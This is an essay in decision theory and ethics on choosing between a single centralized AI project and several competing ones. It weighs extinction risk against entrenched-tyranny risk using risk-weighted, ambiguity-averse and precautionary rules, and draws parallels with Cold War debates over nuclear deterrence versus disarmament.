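In an expected value calculation, a 10% chance of disaster is exactly twice as bad as a 5% chance, and a guessed 10% counts the same as a measured 10%. A cautious government might reject either practice. Giving the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them is *risk aversion*, and preferring known probabilities to unknown ones is *ambiguity aversion*. Calls for "precaution" often mix the two attitudes, although they can support different AI strategies.

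### Ellsberg's urns

The standard way to separate risk aversion from aversion to unknown probabilities comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You choose an urn and win $100 if you draw a red ball from it. Most people choose the first urn, and most still choose it if black wins instead.

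No estimate of what is in the second urn can explain both choices. If you avoided it when red wins because you thought it had fewer than 50 red balls, you must think it has more than 50 black ones, so you should pick it when black wins. Fear of losing doesn't explain the pattern either, since both urns pay $100 or nothing. People dislike not knowing the odds. In Ellsberg's summary, many of them act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen. Ellsberg tried such bets on leading decision theorists, and Leonard Savage was among those who stuck to this pattern after reflection, even though his own axioms forbid it. A minority deliberately chose the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

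Someone who would rather have a sure $40 than a draw from the first urn worth $50 on average is averse to risk, even though she knows the odds exactly.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Economists usually explain the $40 choice by diminishing returns, since the second $50 improves your life less than the first. That explanation doesn't apply to Central and Several, because 0, *v* and 1 already measure how good the outcomes are. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can be averse to risk in value itself. Pettigrew (2022) illustrates this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational.

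Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain in value from each step up to a better one. It multiplies each gain by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of a quarter, so the birdwatcher would choose 26 certain species over the gamble.

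When *v* is between 0 and 1, extinction is the worst outcome, and the risk-weighted value of a strategy is

*v* × *r*(1 − *E*) + (1 − *v*) × *r*(1 − *E* − *T*)

The first term covers the step from extinction up to tyranny, and the second covers the step from tyranny up to freedom. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *v* = 0.4, Central scores 0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.75² = 0.699, and Several scores 0.4 × 0.88² + 0.6 × 0.80² = 0.694. When *v* is negative, the calculation starts from tyranny instead.

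| *v* | Expected value: Central | Expected value: Several | Risk-weighted: Central | Risk-weighted: Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.733 | 0.707 |
| 0.4 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.563 | 0.640 |
| −1 | 0.550 | 0.720 | 0.203 | 0.486 |

At *v* = 0.4, Several has a slightly higher expected value, but a risk-averse chooser would prefer Central because it has less risk of the worst outcome. At *v* = −1, tyranny is the worst outcome, and risk aversion increases Several's lead from 0.17 to 0.28.

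The break-even value only falls from about 0.417 to 0.377, so a good deal of caution changes the choice only for people whose *v* is between those two figures. More caution would lower the break-even value only a little further. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) reports Buchak's rough limit for a reasonable person, which is to care about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half. With *p*², the ratio is three to one. If *r* is a power of *p* that reaches the five-to-one limit, the break-even value is still about 0.354. If *v* is 0 or less, no attitude to risk can favour Central, because Several then has the better chance of both avoiding the worst outcome and reaching the best one.

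Risk aversion also complicates measuring *v* with a gamble between freedom and extinction. A risk-averse person who values tyranny at 0.4 would demand about a 63% chance of freedom, rather than 40%, to give up certain tyranny for the gamble, because 0.63² is roughly 0.4. Using 0.63 as her *v* and then applying Buchak's rule would count her risk aversion twice.

A risk-averse person also cannot use an average *v*. Mogensen points out that Buchak's rule can give different answers for the same choice if we lump several outcomes together before applying it. Suppose nine tyrannies in ten are worth 0.9 and the tenth, under a sadist, is worth −3.8 (invented figures), so that *v* averages 0.43. Expected value narrowly favours Central. The risk-weighted rule also favours Central, by 0.709 to 0.698, if we use the average. But if we treat the sadist's rule as a separate outcome, it favours Several,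 by 0.688 to 0.684, because the sadist's rule replaces extinction as the worst outcome and is more likely under Central. A risk-averse person's choice may therefore depend less on how bad the typical tyranny is than on whether a few tyrannies are worse than extinction.

### Would risk aversion favour an early extinction?

Pettigrew concludes, more drastically, that risk-averse people who accept longtermist values may have to prefer extinction sooner rather than later. In his model, humanity could have a billion happy years or a billion miserable ones, in which most people might be slaves of a small oligarchy. The misery is as bad as the happiness is good. The happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance and the miserable one a 1 in 10 million chance. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to futures that are worth very little by comparison.

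Survival has the higher expected value, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, which represents a milder aversion to risk than *p*², the weight of the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million and that of the miserable one rises to about 15 in 100 million. Misery then counts almost five times as much as happiness, so making extinction slightly more likely improves the gamble. Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to act on this result, and he leaves open what to conclude from it. Many readers will take it as a refutation of the values he started from.

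The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, still a ratio of 100 to 1, the happy future would get about 21 times the weight. Pettigrew finds that his conclusion holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but soon fails for a mildly risk-averse person if the money spent on survival also improves the odds of a good future.

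Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever your attitude to risk, it is better to replace some probability of a miserable future with an equal probability of a good one than with an equal probability of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could cause extinction peacefully. Violent methods would probably cause great suffering and could leave survivors in a worse world.

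Central and Several support their reply. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *v* = −2, Central scores −0.16, which is worse than certain extinction at 0. But Several scores 0.33, so a risk-averse person would choose Several. Her fear of tyranny is a reason to avoid concentrating power, and it becomes a reason to prefer extinction only if every available strategy carries too much risk of tyranny.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, but he thinks the leader should turn back. Most people are risk-averse, so he infers that choices about humanity's future should be risk-averse too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the example shows only that it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent.

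They add that future people's attitudes to risk can depend on what we choose. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will be cautious but face a risky life, or a child later, who will love risk but have a safe, moderately happy life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude will favour the other choice. The same could happen with AI strategies if one produced a cautious population and the other a risk-loving one.

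Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 5, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. If both use *p*², each values the toss at 2.75 and prefers the certain 5. Pettigrew applies their attitude to *total* welfare, which is 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so he would toss the coin against the wishes of both. Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that he owes them a justification for the attitude to risk he uses, rather than for the choice itself, because they were considering their own welfare and he was considering the total. His answer is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the climbers example persuasive, since their leader was trying to do what they would have wanted.

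### Choosing by the worst forecast

Buchak's rule needs exact probabilities, and the available forecasts of extinction and tyranny are far too rough to supply them. Suppose we have only probability ranges for each strategy. The ranges used here are also invented.

| Strategy | Extinction | Entrenched tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 2–10% | 10–40% |
| Several | 5–30% | 4–12% |

The best-known rule for such cases is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. It finds each strategy's lowest expected value across every set of probabilities within the ranges, then picks the strategy for which that value is highest. Here, each strategy's expected value is lowest when both risks are at the top of their ranges. Central then has a 10% risk of extinction and a 40% risk of tyranny, for a value of 0.50 + 0.40*v*. Several has risks of 30% and 12%, for a value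 of 0.58 + 0.12*v*.

Maxmin favours Several at *v* = 0, by 0.58 to 0.50, and Central at *v* = 0.5, by 0.70 to 0.64. The break-even value is about 0.286, so in this example ambiguity aversion helps Central more than risk aversion did. That result depends on the particular ranges, because maxmin penalises whichever strategy has the worse upper limits and gives no extra weight to either extinction or tyranny. If better evidence narrowed Central's risk of tyranny to 15–25%, Central would win even at *v* = 0, by 0.65 to 0.58. If it instead narrowed Several's risk of extinction to 5–20%, Several would win even at *v* = 0.5, by 0.74 to 0.70.

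Maxmin is extremely pessimistic. The *alpha* version, based on a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. When α = 1, it is the same as maxmin.

| *v* | Central, worst to best | Several, worst to best | Choice at α = 1 | Choice at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 to 0.880 | 0.580 to 0.910 | Several | Several |
| 0.3 | 0.620 to 0.910 | 0.616 to 0.922 | Central | Several |
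| 0.5 | 0.700 to 0.930 | 0.640 to 0.930 | Central | Central |

Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the worst case and a best estimate, with more weight on the best estimate the more you trust it. With the original percentages as best estimates and *v* = 0.4, it favours Central unless the best estimate gets more than about 94% of the weight. The threshold is this high because Several scores only slightly better on the best estimates (0.832 to 0.830) but clearly worse in the worst case (0.628 to 0.660).

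The *smooth* model, by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, takes every forecast into account instead of only the extremes. It gives each forecast a probability of being right and applies a concave function to the expected values before averaging them, so that a value below the average lowers the result more than a value equally far above it raises it. Suppose *v* is 0.4, and there is a one in ten chance that the worst forecasts are right for both strategies and a nine in ten chance that the best ones are. Several has the higher plain average, 0.896 to Central's 0.894. If we replace each expected value *x* with −1/*x*, take the average and convert it back to the original scale, Central is higher, by 0.885 to 0.884.

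One objection to the smooth model is that someone who can put probabilities on the forecasts seems to know the odds after all. If there is a one in ten chance that Central's extinction risk is 10%, and otherwise it is 2%, the overall risk is 2.8%. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss this problem, which Savage raised, and think there is a strong case that it is incoherent to have exact probabilities for the forecasts but not for the events themselves. A defender of the smooth model can reply that a firm 2.8% and an average of conflicting forecasts may call for different behaviour, as the two urns do.

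### Not knowing how bad tyranny is

The value of *v* is at least as uncertain as the probabilities. Maxmin can handle this by using the lowest *v* in the range. If *v* could be anything from −1 to 0.5, the worst case is *v* = −1, where Several scores 0.46 and Central scores 0.10. Central has a higher chance of ending in tyranny, so uncertainty about how bad tyranny would be lowers its worst-case score more.

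But this result depends on a choice of scale that made no difference under expected value with a known *v*. Setting extinction at 0 and freedom at 1 puts all the uncertainty on tyranny. If we instead set tyranny at 0 and freedom at 1, the same range of opinions makes extinction the uncertain outcome, worth anywhere from −1 (when *v* is 0.5) to 0.5 (when *v* is −1). Maxmin then evaluates extinction at −1, and the choice reverses, with Central winning by 0.40 to 0.28, even though we have learned nothing new about either disaster.

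So a government can't settle the matter just by being cautious about values. It first has to decide whether to hold fixed how much better freedom is than extinction, or how much better freedom is than tyranny, when its moral opinions change. This is the problem of comparing moral theories again, and ambiguity aversion makes it worse.

### Reversed plans and unwanted information

Someone who maximises expected value has no reason to avoid free information, because she can always ignore it. But risk-averse and ambiguity-averse people can be worse off, by their own standards, for learning something.

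Suppose *v* is 0.35 and there is a 50% chance that AI is so easy to control, and power so easy to keep divided, that both strategies lead to a free future. Otherwise, the risks are twice as high as in the original example: 10% extinction and 40% tyranny for Central, and 24% and 16% for Several. The overall chances are the same as before. A government with *r*(*p*) = *p*² prefers Several, by 0.687 to 0.682.

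Now suppose a free test would show which world we are in. After good news, the choice doesn't matter. After bad news, the government prefers Central, by 0.446 to 0.436. The test can only make the government switch to a strategy it now considers worse, so it would rather not run the test. Several has the higher expected value both before and after the bad news.

Ambiguity aversion causes the same problem in another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on "black or yellow", which has exactly 60 winning balls, than on "red or yellow", which could have anywhere from 30 to 90. Suppose they then learn that the ball drawn is not yellow. They must now choose between black and red, and under maxmin they switch to red, because there may be no black balls.

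A government that developed superintelligence and avoided safety tests would be alarming. One reply is that it could commit to Several in advance, whatever the test result. But it would then have to carry out a plan it no longer thought best, and its successors might not carry it out. Buchak replies that free information might mislead us, so a cautious person may reasonably decline it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case that her reply doesn't cover, because it involves gaining an ability rather than information. Suppose there is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, as bad as the utopias are good. Someone who uses *p*² considers this gamble too risky for any planet. But they would rather end civilisation on their own planet now than wait for a technology that might let them also prevent civilisation on a neighbouring planet.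 On a scale where a utopia is worth 100, ending civilisation now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a likely middle outcome, two empty planets, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

These cases are a reason not to apply the rules mechanically. They don't prove that maximizing expected value is right, since many people would still choose the 49 certain species after considering them. A government can protect itself by treating a reluctance to learn as a warning that its decision rule has gone wrong.

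### Where the ranges come from

Maxmin can also be arbitrary. At *v* = 0.5, it picks Central because Several's extinction risk might be as high as 30%. It would pick Several if the upper limit were 20%, and nobody knows how to show that 30% belongs in the range but 35% doesn't. This means that anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by adding a more pessimistic forecast to the range.

Supporters of ranges can answer that a single number is no less arbitrary and makes the arbitrariness harder to notice. It also helps to calculate the risk at which the choice changes. At *v* = 0.5, with Central's ranges as they are, maxmin favours Central only if Several's extinction risk could exceed 24%. Experts can argue about whether a risk above 24% is credible, which is easier than agreeing on the exact risk.

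Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin and the alpha version give too much weight to the extreme forecasts. If two strategies did about equally well on the best and worst forecasts, both rules would rate them about equally, even if one strategy did much better on all the moderate forecasts.

### Good enough across many forecasts

*Robust satisficing* is meant to use the whole range. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Policy analysts use similar methods when nobody can agree on probabilities. For example, Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate policy study that compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

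Suppose *v* is 0.4 and we count an expected value of 0.75 as good enough. If every combination of risks within the ranges counts equally, Central meets this standard in about 72% of them and Several in about 61%. If the standard is 0.85, Several meets it in about 21% and Central in about 17%. A government that mainly wants to avoid a very bad gamble would therefore choose Central, and a more ambitious one would choose Several. The choice depends on the standard, much as it depends on *r* and α in the other rules.

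Analysts often measure success by regret, meaning how far a strategy falls short of the best available one. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even if no strategy could have prevented it. They also compare forecasts to voters. Suppose Several does best under 60% of the forecasts and Central does best under 40%. If we split Several into two slightly different versions and count each forecast as one vote for the strategy that does best under it, each version might get 30%, and Central would win. If each forecast instead counts as a vote for every strategy that meets a fixed standard, the split gives Central no advantage.

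However, saying that a strategy succeeds in 72% of the combinations looks very much like giving each combination an equal probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the evidence may support only the range of forecasts as a whole, in which case the forecasts are not rival guesses at one correct probability. Counting the forecasts under which a strategy succeeds would then measure how widely it succeeds, not how likely it is to succeed. They are unsure how convincing this is, and it is harder to believe when analysts count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

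### Cluelessness

All of these rules assume that we can at least put bounds on the risks. Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for the worry that we have no idea whether an action's total effects will be good or bad. Some unknown effects don't matter to the decision. For example, either strategy will change who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a tyrant, but we have no reason to think this is more likely under Central than under Several.

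In the harder cases, there are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Central might prevent a reckless race between companies, but it might also provoke a rival state into a reckless attack. Several might protect freedom, or it might hand control to whichever company cares least about safety. If the ranges of probability we can justify are wide enough, some forecasts will favour Central and others Several at almost any plausible *v*. A permissive rule then allows both, while maxmin gives an answer that depends on where we stopped adding forecasts. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because the effects of continuing on the present course are just as hard to foresee. Gregory Kavka's rule for nuclear strategy, to minimise the chance of any disaster, requires less information than expected value, but we would still have to know which strategy makes a disaster more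 likely.

Someone who is clueless about whether Central or Several is better may still be able to rank a third strategy above both. Suppose the third strategy, several projects with strong safeguards, has an extinction risk of 2–9% and a tyranny risk of 4–11% (invented ranges again). For every *v* below 1, its worst case is better than either rival's worst case, and its best case is better than either rival's best case. We could therefore choose it under both maxmin and the alpha version without knowing *v* or α exactly, but only if there is good evidence that the safeguards keep the risks that low.

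## The same choice in the Cold War: nuclear war or Soviet domination

Kavka devised his rule for an older choice between mass death and lost freedom. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies could keep their nuclear weapons and risk a nuclear war, or give them up and risk Soviet domination. The popular version of the question was whether it was better to be "red" or dead.

In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell preferred Communist domination to the prospect of nuclear war, according to a *Time* report relayed by Christianity Today, an American magazine that was appalled by his view. He reportedly thought nuclear disarmament would probably bring such domination. Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued the point in *The New Leader* that year. Hook (1962) later wrote in *Partisan Review* that it was absurd to think war and surrender were the only alternatives,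 because the balance of terror was preventing both and might continue to do so until the two sides disarmed together under proper controls. He also warned that the West could end up with both Communist domination and nuclear destruction.

Hook doubted that anyone could undo a surrender. Hitler's opponents could look to countries that were still free or still fighting him, but a Communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that hid a resistance movement. People who had disarmed to escape destruction would have the same reason to hand the resisters over. This was an early argument about lock-in, in which a regime would keep power through nuclear weapons rather than the AI soldiers that later writers describe.

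The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who published a book about the atomic bomb in 1958, thought that the bomb could destroy life and that totalitarian rule could destroy everything that makes life worth living. He therefore did not accept that survival must always come first.

### Kavka's rule

In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), Kavka asks, as a utilitarian would, which policy is better for humanity. Unilateral disarmament carries a risk of Soviet domination, while nuclear deterrence carries a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war. Kavka argues that neither maximizing expected value nor maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad) is a very plausible rule for such a choice.

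The trouble with expected value is a lack of numbers. In the simplest case, deterrence can fail only through war, with probability *p*, and disarmament can fail only through domination, with probability *q*. With war in the place of extinction and domination in the place of tyranny, the exchange rate makes deterrence the better policy when

*p* < *q*(1 − *v*)

Kavka supposes we know that war is less likely than domination and also worse, but not how much less likely or how much worse. That isn't enough to tell whether the inequality holds. For example, if *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%, deterrence is better at *v* = 0.5 and worse at *v* = 0.9.

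Maximin requires no numerical estimates, and it favours disarmament because domination is less bad than war. But it would do so even if the chance of war were one in a million and domination were almost certain, so it ignores what we do know about the probabilities. It is even less useful for choosing between Central and Several, since either could end in extinction.

Kavka's alternative is the *disaster avoidance principle*, which McMahan (1986) quotes and criticises in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. It applies to choices between potential disasters under "two-dimensional uncertainty", where the chooser can confidently rank the outcomes' probabilities and values but has no reliable figures for either. Kavka considers it rational then to pick the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He adds that the rule loses its force if war is likely even under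 deterrence, because avoiding disaster is then "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting how bad it is matters more.

Suppose a patient must choose between an operation that might kill her and one that is more likely to leave her completely paralysed. If nobody can give her figures, she might sensibly choose the first, because it offers the better chance of escaping both disasters. It would be foolish to reason the same way if the second operation risked paralysing only her little finger. The rule is plausible only when the two disasters are similarly bad.

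Kavka thinks that nuclear war and Soviet domination would both be disasters, that nobody has reliable figures for either, and that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. He concludes that deterrence offers the better chance of avoiding both disasters and is therefore permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

Deterrence also raises a moral problem, because it may work only if a country really intends to retaliate. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might raise enough fallout and dust to wipe out the rest of humanity. Most people think it is wrong to intend to do what you know is wrong. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that this intention is meant to prevent the attack that would call for retaliation, so forming it can be right even though acting on it would be wrong.

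His reply assumes that utilitarian considerations override others when a vast amount of harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and the most useful act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. So this defence of deterrence, like the disaster avoidance principle, depends on war being unlikely.

### Applying the rule to Central and Several

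Several resembles deterrence because it carries more risk of extinction, and Central resembles disarmament because it carries more risk of domination. The total risk of disaster is 25% under Central and 20% under Several, so Several is the better choice under both Kavka's rule and Bostrom's maxipok rule, whatever *v* is.

The rule in effect sets *v* at 0, because expected value also equals the chance of a free future when tyranny is worth nothing. If *v* is actually 0.9, choosing Several lowers expected value by 0.058, almost as much as adding six percentage points of extinction risk would.

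Given the break-even value of *v*, Kavka's rule agrees with expected value only if extinction is less than 12/7, or about 1.7, times as bad as tyranny, so it isn't enough for the two disasters to be of the same order of magnitude. The limit would be much higher if Several removed 70 points of tyranny risk while adding the same 7 points of extinction risk.

A more basic problem is that the rule is meant for people without reliable figures, but adding up the totals requires them. Knowing only the order of the four risks isn't enough. From most to least likely, they are tyranny under Central, extinction under Several, tyranny under Several and extinction under Central. If we cut Central's tyranny risk from 20% to 13%, the order stays the same, but Central's total falls to 18% and the rule now picks Central.

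McMahan found this gap in Kavka's original argument. A nuclear war could happen even after the United States disarmed, and the Soviet Union might achieve domination despite deterrence. So besides assuming that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, Kavka must assume that war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. The equivalent assumption for AI is that extinction under Central is at least as likely as tyranny under Several. This is false in the running example, where the probabilities are 5% and 8% respectively.

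It is hard to see how we could be confident about the totals without knowing their parts. With the invented ranges used for maxmin expected utility, Central's total could be anywhere from 12% to 50%, and Several's from 9% to 42%.

Kavka's exception for likely disasters matters to anyone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy. Suppose Several has an 80% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of tyranny, while Central has risks of 30% and 60% (also invented). Under the rule, Several is the better choice because its combined risk is 85%, compared with 90% for Central, even though Central would cut the risk of extinction by 50 points. At *v* = 0.5, Central's expected value is 0.40 and Several's is 0.175. Limiting the damage is clearly more important here than maximising a slim chance of avoiding it.

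The rule also needs a sharp line between disasters and everything else. Suppose competition under Several has an 8% chance of causing a war that kills a billion people but from which humanity eventually recovers, compared with 1% under Central. The running example would count that future as a free one. If we call the war a disaster, the total chance of disaster becomes 26% under Central and 28% under Several, and the choice switches from Several to Central. McMahan has to draw a similar line when he counts one or two Soviet nuclear strikes, made to force a surrender, as part of the harm of domination rather than as a nuclear war. Expected value doesn't need this line because it can give the war its own value.

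Similar problems affect other rules that give priority to avoiding catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that a rational response may depend on whether we have numerical probabilities, only comparative ones, or neither. Kavka's rule is for the middle case, but taken literally it would accept any sacrifice of ordinary welfare for a slightly lower risk of disaster. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, most defenders of precautionary rules avoid this by allowing some trade-offs, but then struggle to make their rules consistent with those trade-offs. Impossibility results show that precautionary rules conflict with other reasonable requirements. Defenders have argued that these results don't apply when uncertainty is severe, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to those cases.

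Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, takes the opposite approach to Kavka's. He argues that we must make a moral judgement about how bad a climate disaster would be before we can know whether a small chance of it should decide climate policy. Kavka's rule also needs this kind of judgement, though it seems not to, because we have to tell whether the two disasters are close enough in badness for the rule to apply.

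### The case for disarmament

Other philosophers defended disarmament. Douglas Lackey's *Missiles and Morals* (1982) also judges nuclear strategies by their consequences, but it favours disarmament on expected value. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey objects to the risks that deterrence imposes. This objection is deontological, meaning that it is based on duties rather than results, so it could stand even if deterrence gave humanity the best odds.

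McMahan argues from consequences without claiming to know the exact odds. He considers a policy better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. This holds only if the increase in likelihood is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy's other effects do not outweigh the benefit.

He thinks that replacing American nuclear weapons with a strong conventional defence would pass this test. Deterrence had led both sides to build weapons suited to a first strike, and frequent false alarms could have started a war by mistake. Deterrence also encouraged other countries to get the bomb. Without American missiles to fear, the Soviet Union would have had no defensive reason to attack. It might have tried nuclear blackmail, but it would have risked provoking the United States and others into arming against it, and would then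 have had to govern a vast and hostile country.

Russell Hardin suggests two ways that American disarmament could still lead to nuclear war. The Soviet Union might attack the United States to stop it from rearming, or attack China once the United States had disarmed. McMahan replies that preventing rearmament would mean destroying every American reactor, which would spread fallout around the globe. He also thinks the United States was extremely unlikely to retaliate on China's behalf anyway, so disarmament would change little. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on Soviet leaders being cautious. If Hardin's scenarios were likely enough, they would supply the assumption missing from Kavka's argument.

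McMahan's test doesn't settle the choice between Central and Several. Choosing Central removes 7 points of extinction risk and adds 12 points of tyranny risk, and the test gives no way to tell whether 12 is "significantly greater" than 7. The test is better supported when tyranny risk rises by no more than extinction risk falls, because expected value then gives the same answer for any *v* above 0. McMahan concedes that deterrence might be reasonable if disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain.

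### Future generations

McMahan's most distinctive argument is about people not yet born. Supporters of deterrence could argue that future people would lose nothing if a war prevented their existence, but would suffer under Soviet rule. McMahan answers with the non-identity problem. Most later subjects of Soviet rule would not have existed without it, so it would not make them worse off if their lives were worth living. Any reason to spare them must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on harm to particular people. He thinks it matters more, impersonally, that future people exist than that they escape Soviet rule, especially since that rule would not last forever.

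McMahan supports this with an argument against the asymmetry in population ethics. He thinks the best explanation of why it is wrong to create a miserable child is that doing so harms the child. If so, creating a happy child must benefit that child. Since we have a moral reason to benefit people, we have a reason to make sure that happy people exist.

A defender of the asymmetry can reply that a miserable child exists to complain, whereas nobody misses out if a happy child is never born. McMahan answers by imagining a policy that slightly benefits people alive today but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy also changes who is born, so it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet it seems wrong. This shows that an act can be wrong without a victim, but it doesn't follow that failing to create happy people is wrong.

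McMahan also sees that the number of lives prevented can't fully explain why extinction would be so bad. If humanity could double its future population by settling a second planet, failing to do so would prevent about as many lives as extinction would, yet extinction seems far worse. He thinks this is because extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of present lives, since people rely on later generations to continue their work. Part of this argument also applies to tyranny. If an entrenched ruler stopped culture from developing or designed subjects to want only to follow orders, much of what McMahan wants to preserve would be lost even though humanity survived.

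His view also implies that even if each of us would risk death to defend our country, it doesn't follow that we should all accept the risk of nuclear destruction. A soldier who risks his own life can expect others to survive him, whereas nuclear destruction could kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing.

### Limits of the comparison

McMahan expected Soviet rule to end, and it did in 1991. This is only weak evidence that a Soviet world empire would have ended too, because the real Soviet Union always had freer and richer rivals, and the empire Hook feared would have had none. It is even weaker evidence that an AI-backed tyranny would end, because such a tyranny might not depend on human soldiers or mortal leaders.

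Nuclear war might not have killed everyone. When McMahan wrote his essay in 1983, most scientists seemed to think extinction unlikely, though he added a note that research on "nuclear winter" had since made it look much more likely. Suppose a war had a 10% chance of causing extinction, and humanity otherwise recovered fully. Suppose also that Soviet domination had a 10% chance of being permanent and worthless, and otherwise did no lasting damage. With these invented figures, the expected loss from each disaster is about a tenth of the value of the long-run future, which makes them close enough in size for Kavka's rule to apply. In the choice between Central and Several, extinction is certain to be final, so it would be ten times as bad as a tyranny like the Soviet one in this example.

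People also knew far more about Soviet rule than anyone knows about rule by the owner of a superintelligence. McMahan could point out that most people in the Soviet bloc found their lives worth living, and ask whether you would rather have been a dissident in Poland or in the Shah's Iran. He could also argue that people who preferred death to domination could still kill themselves, whereas nuclear war would give no choice to those who preferred to live. A tyrant with enough control over people's bodies or minds could prevent suicide. Both sides of the nuclear debate could usually agree that war was worse than domination, but with AI people disagree about whether extinction or entrenched tyranny would be worse.

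The largest difference from the Cold War is that AI may cause either disaster without a foreign enemy. Deterrence and disarmament both work by changing what a foreign government wants or fears. A misaligned AI system could kill everyone even if all governments were on friendly terms, and the future tyrant could be the head of the project meant to protect us. Threatening retaliation would not fix a flaw in an AI system's goals. Giving up AI also would not put a known rival in charge if everyone else gave it up too.

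The nuclear debate also included third strategies. McMahan discusses minimal deterrence, which means keeping only the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack. He thinks it might reduce the risk of war without increasing the risk of domination, which would make it better than the existing policy. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye 2023), written almost four decades after Nye's own book on the subject, likewise concludes that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to lower it. McMahan also thinks the Soviet response to minimal deterrence would provide evidence about how safe complete disarmament would be. A short, verified slowdown of AI development could provide similar evidence about a rival's intentions before anyone built an enforcement authority that would be hard to dismantle.

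## Whether the two risks are independent

A policy that changes the risk of extinction usually changes the risk of entrenched tyranny too. The two risks also can't be statistically independent, because no future counts as both. If they were independent and each had a 20% chance, 4% of futures would contain both. Policymakers mainly need to know how much changing one risk raises or lowers the other.

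The two risks can be connected in four ways. Extinction leaves nobody to rule, so preventing it creates more futures in which a tyrant could take power. The two disasters may share a cause, such as a reckless race to build AI. One disaster may lead to the other or prevent it. The same evidence, such as a test showing that AI systems obey orders, may change our estimates of both risks.

### Only survivors can have a tyrant

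Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, and a quarter of the futures in which humanity survives end in tyranny. The chance of tyranny is then also 20% (a quarter of 80%), and the chance of a free future is 60%. If a safety measure halves the risk of extinction, and a quarter of the futures in which humanity survives still end in tyranny, the risk of tyranny rises to 22.5% simply because humanity is more likely to survive.

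Success in controlling AI might also help people who want to seize power. The last row of the table covers a case where this success raises the chance of tyranny given survival from 25% to 40%. All of these figures are invented.

| Situation | Extinction | Tyranny | Free future | Value at *v* = 0 | Value at *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Extinction risk halved | 10% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 0.675 | 0.788 |
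| Extinction risk halved, tyranny likelier among survivors | 10% | 36% | 54% | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The safety measure is a clear gain at both values of *v* if it raises the risk of tyranny only by making survival more likely. If it also makes tyranny more likely if humanity survives, the measure is a loss at *v* = 0, breaks even at *v* = 0.375, and is a small gain at *v* = 0.5.

If *c* is the chance of tyranny given survival, the expected value is

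(1 − *E*) × [1 − *c*(1 − *v*)]

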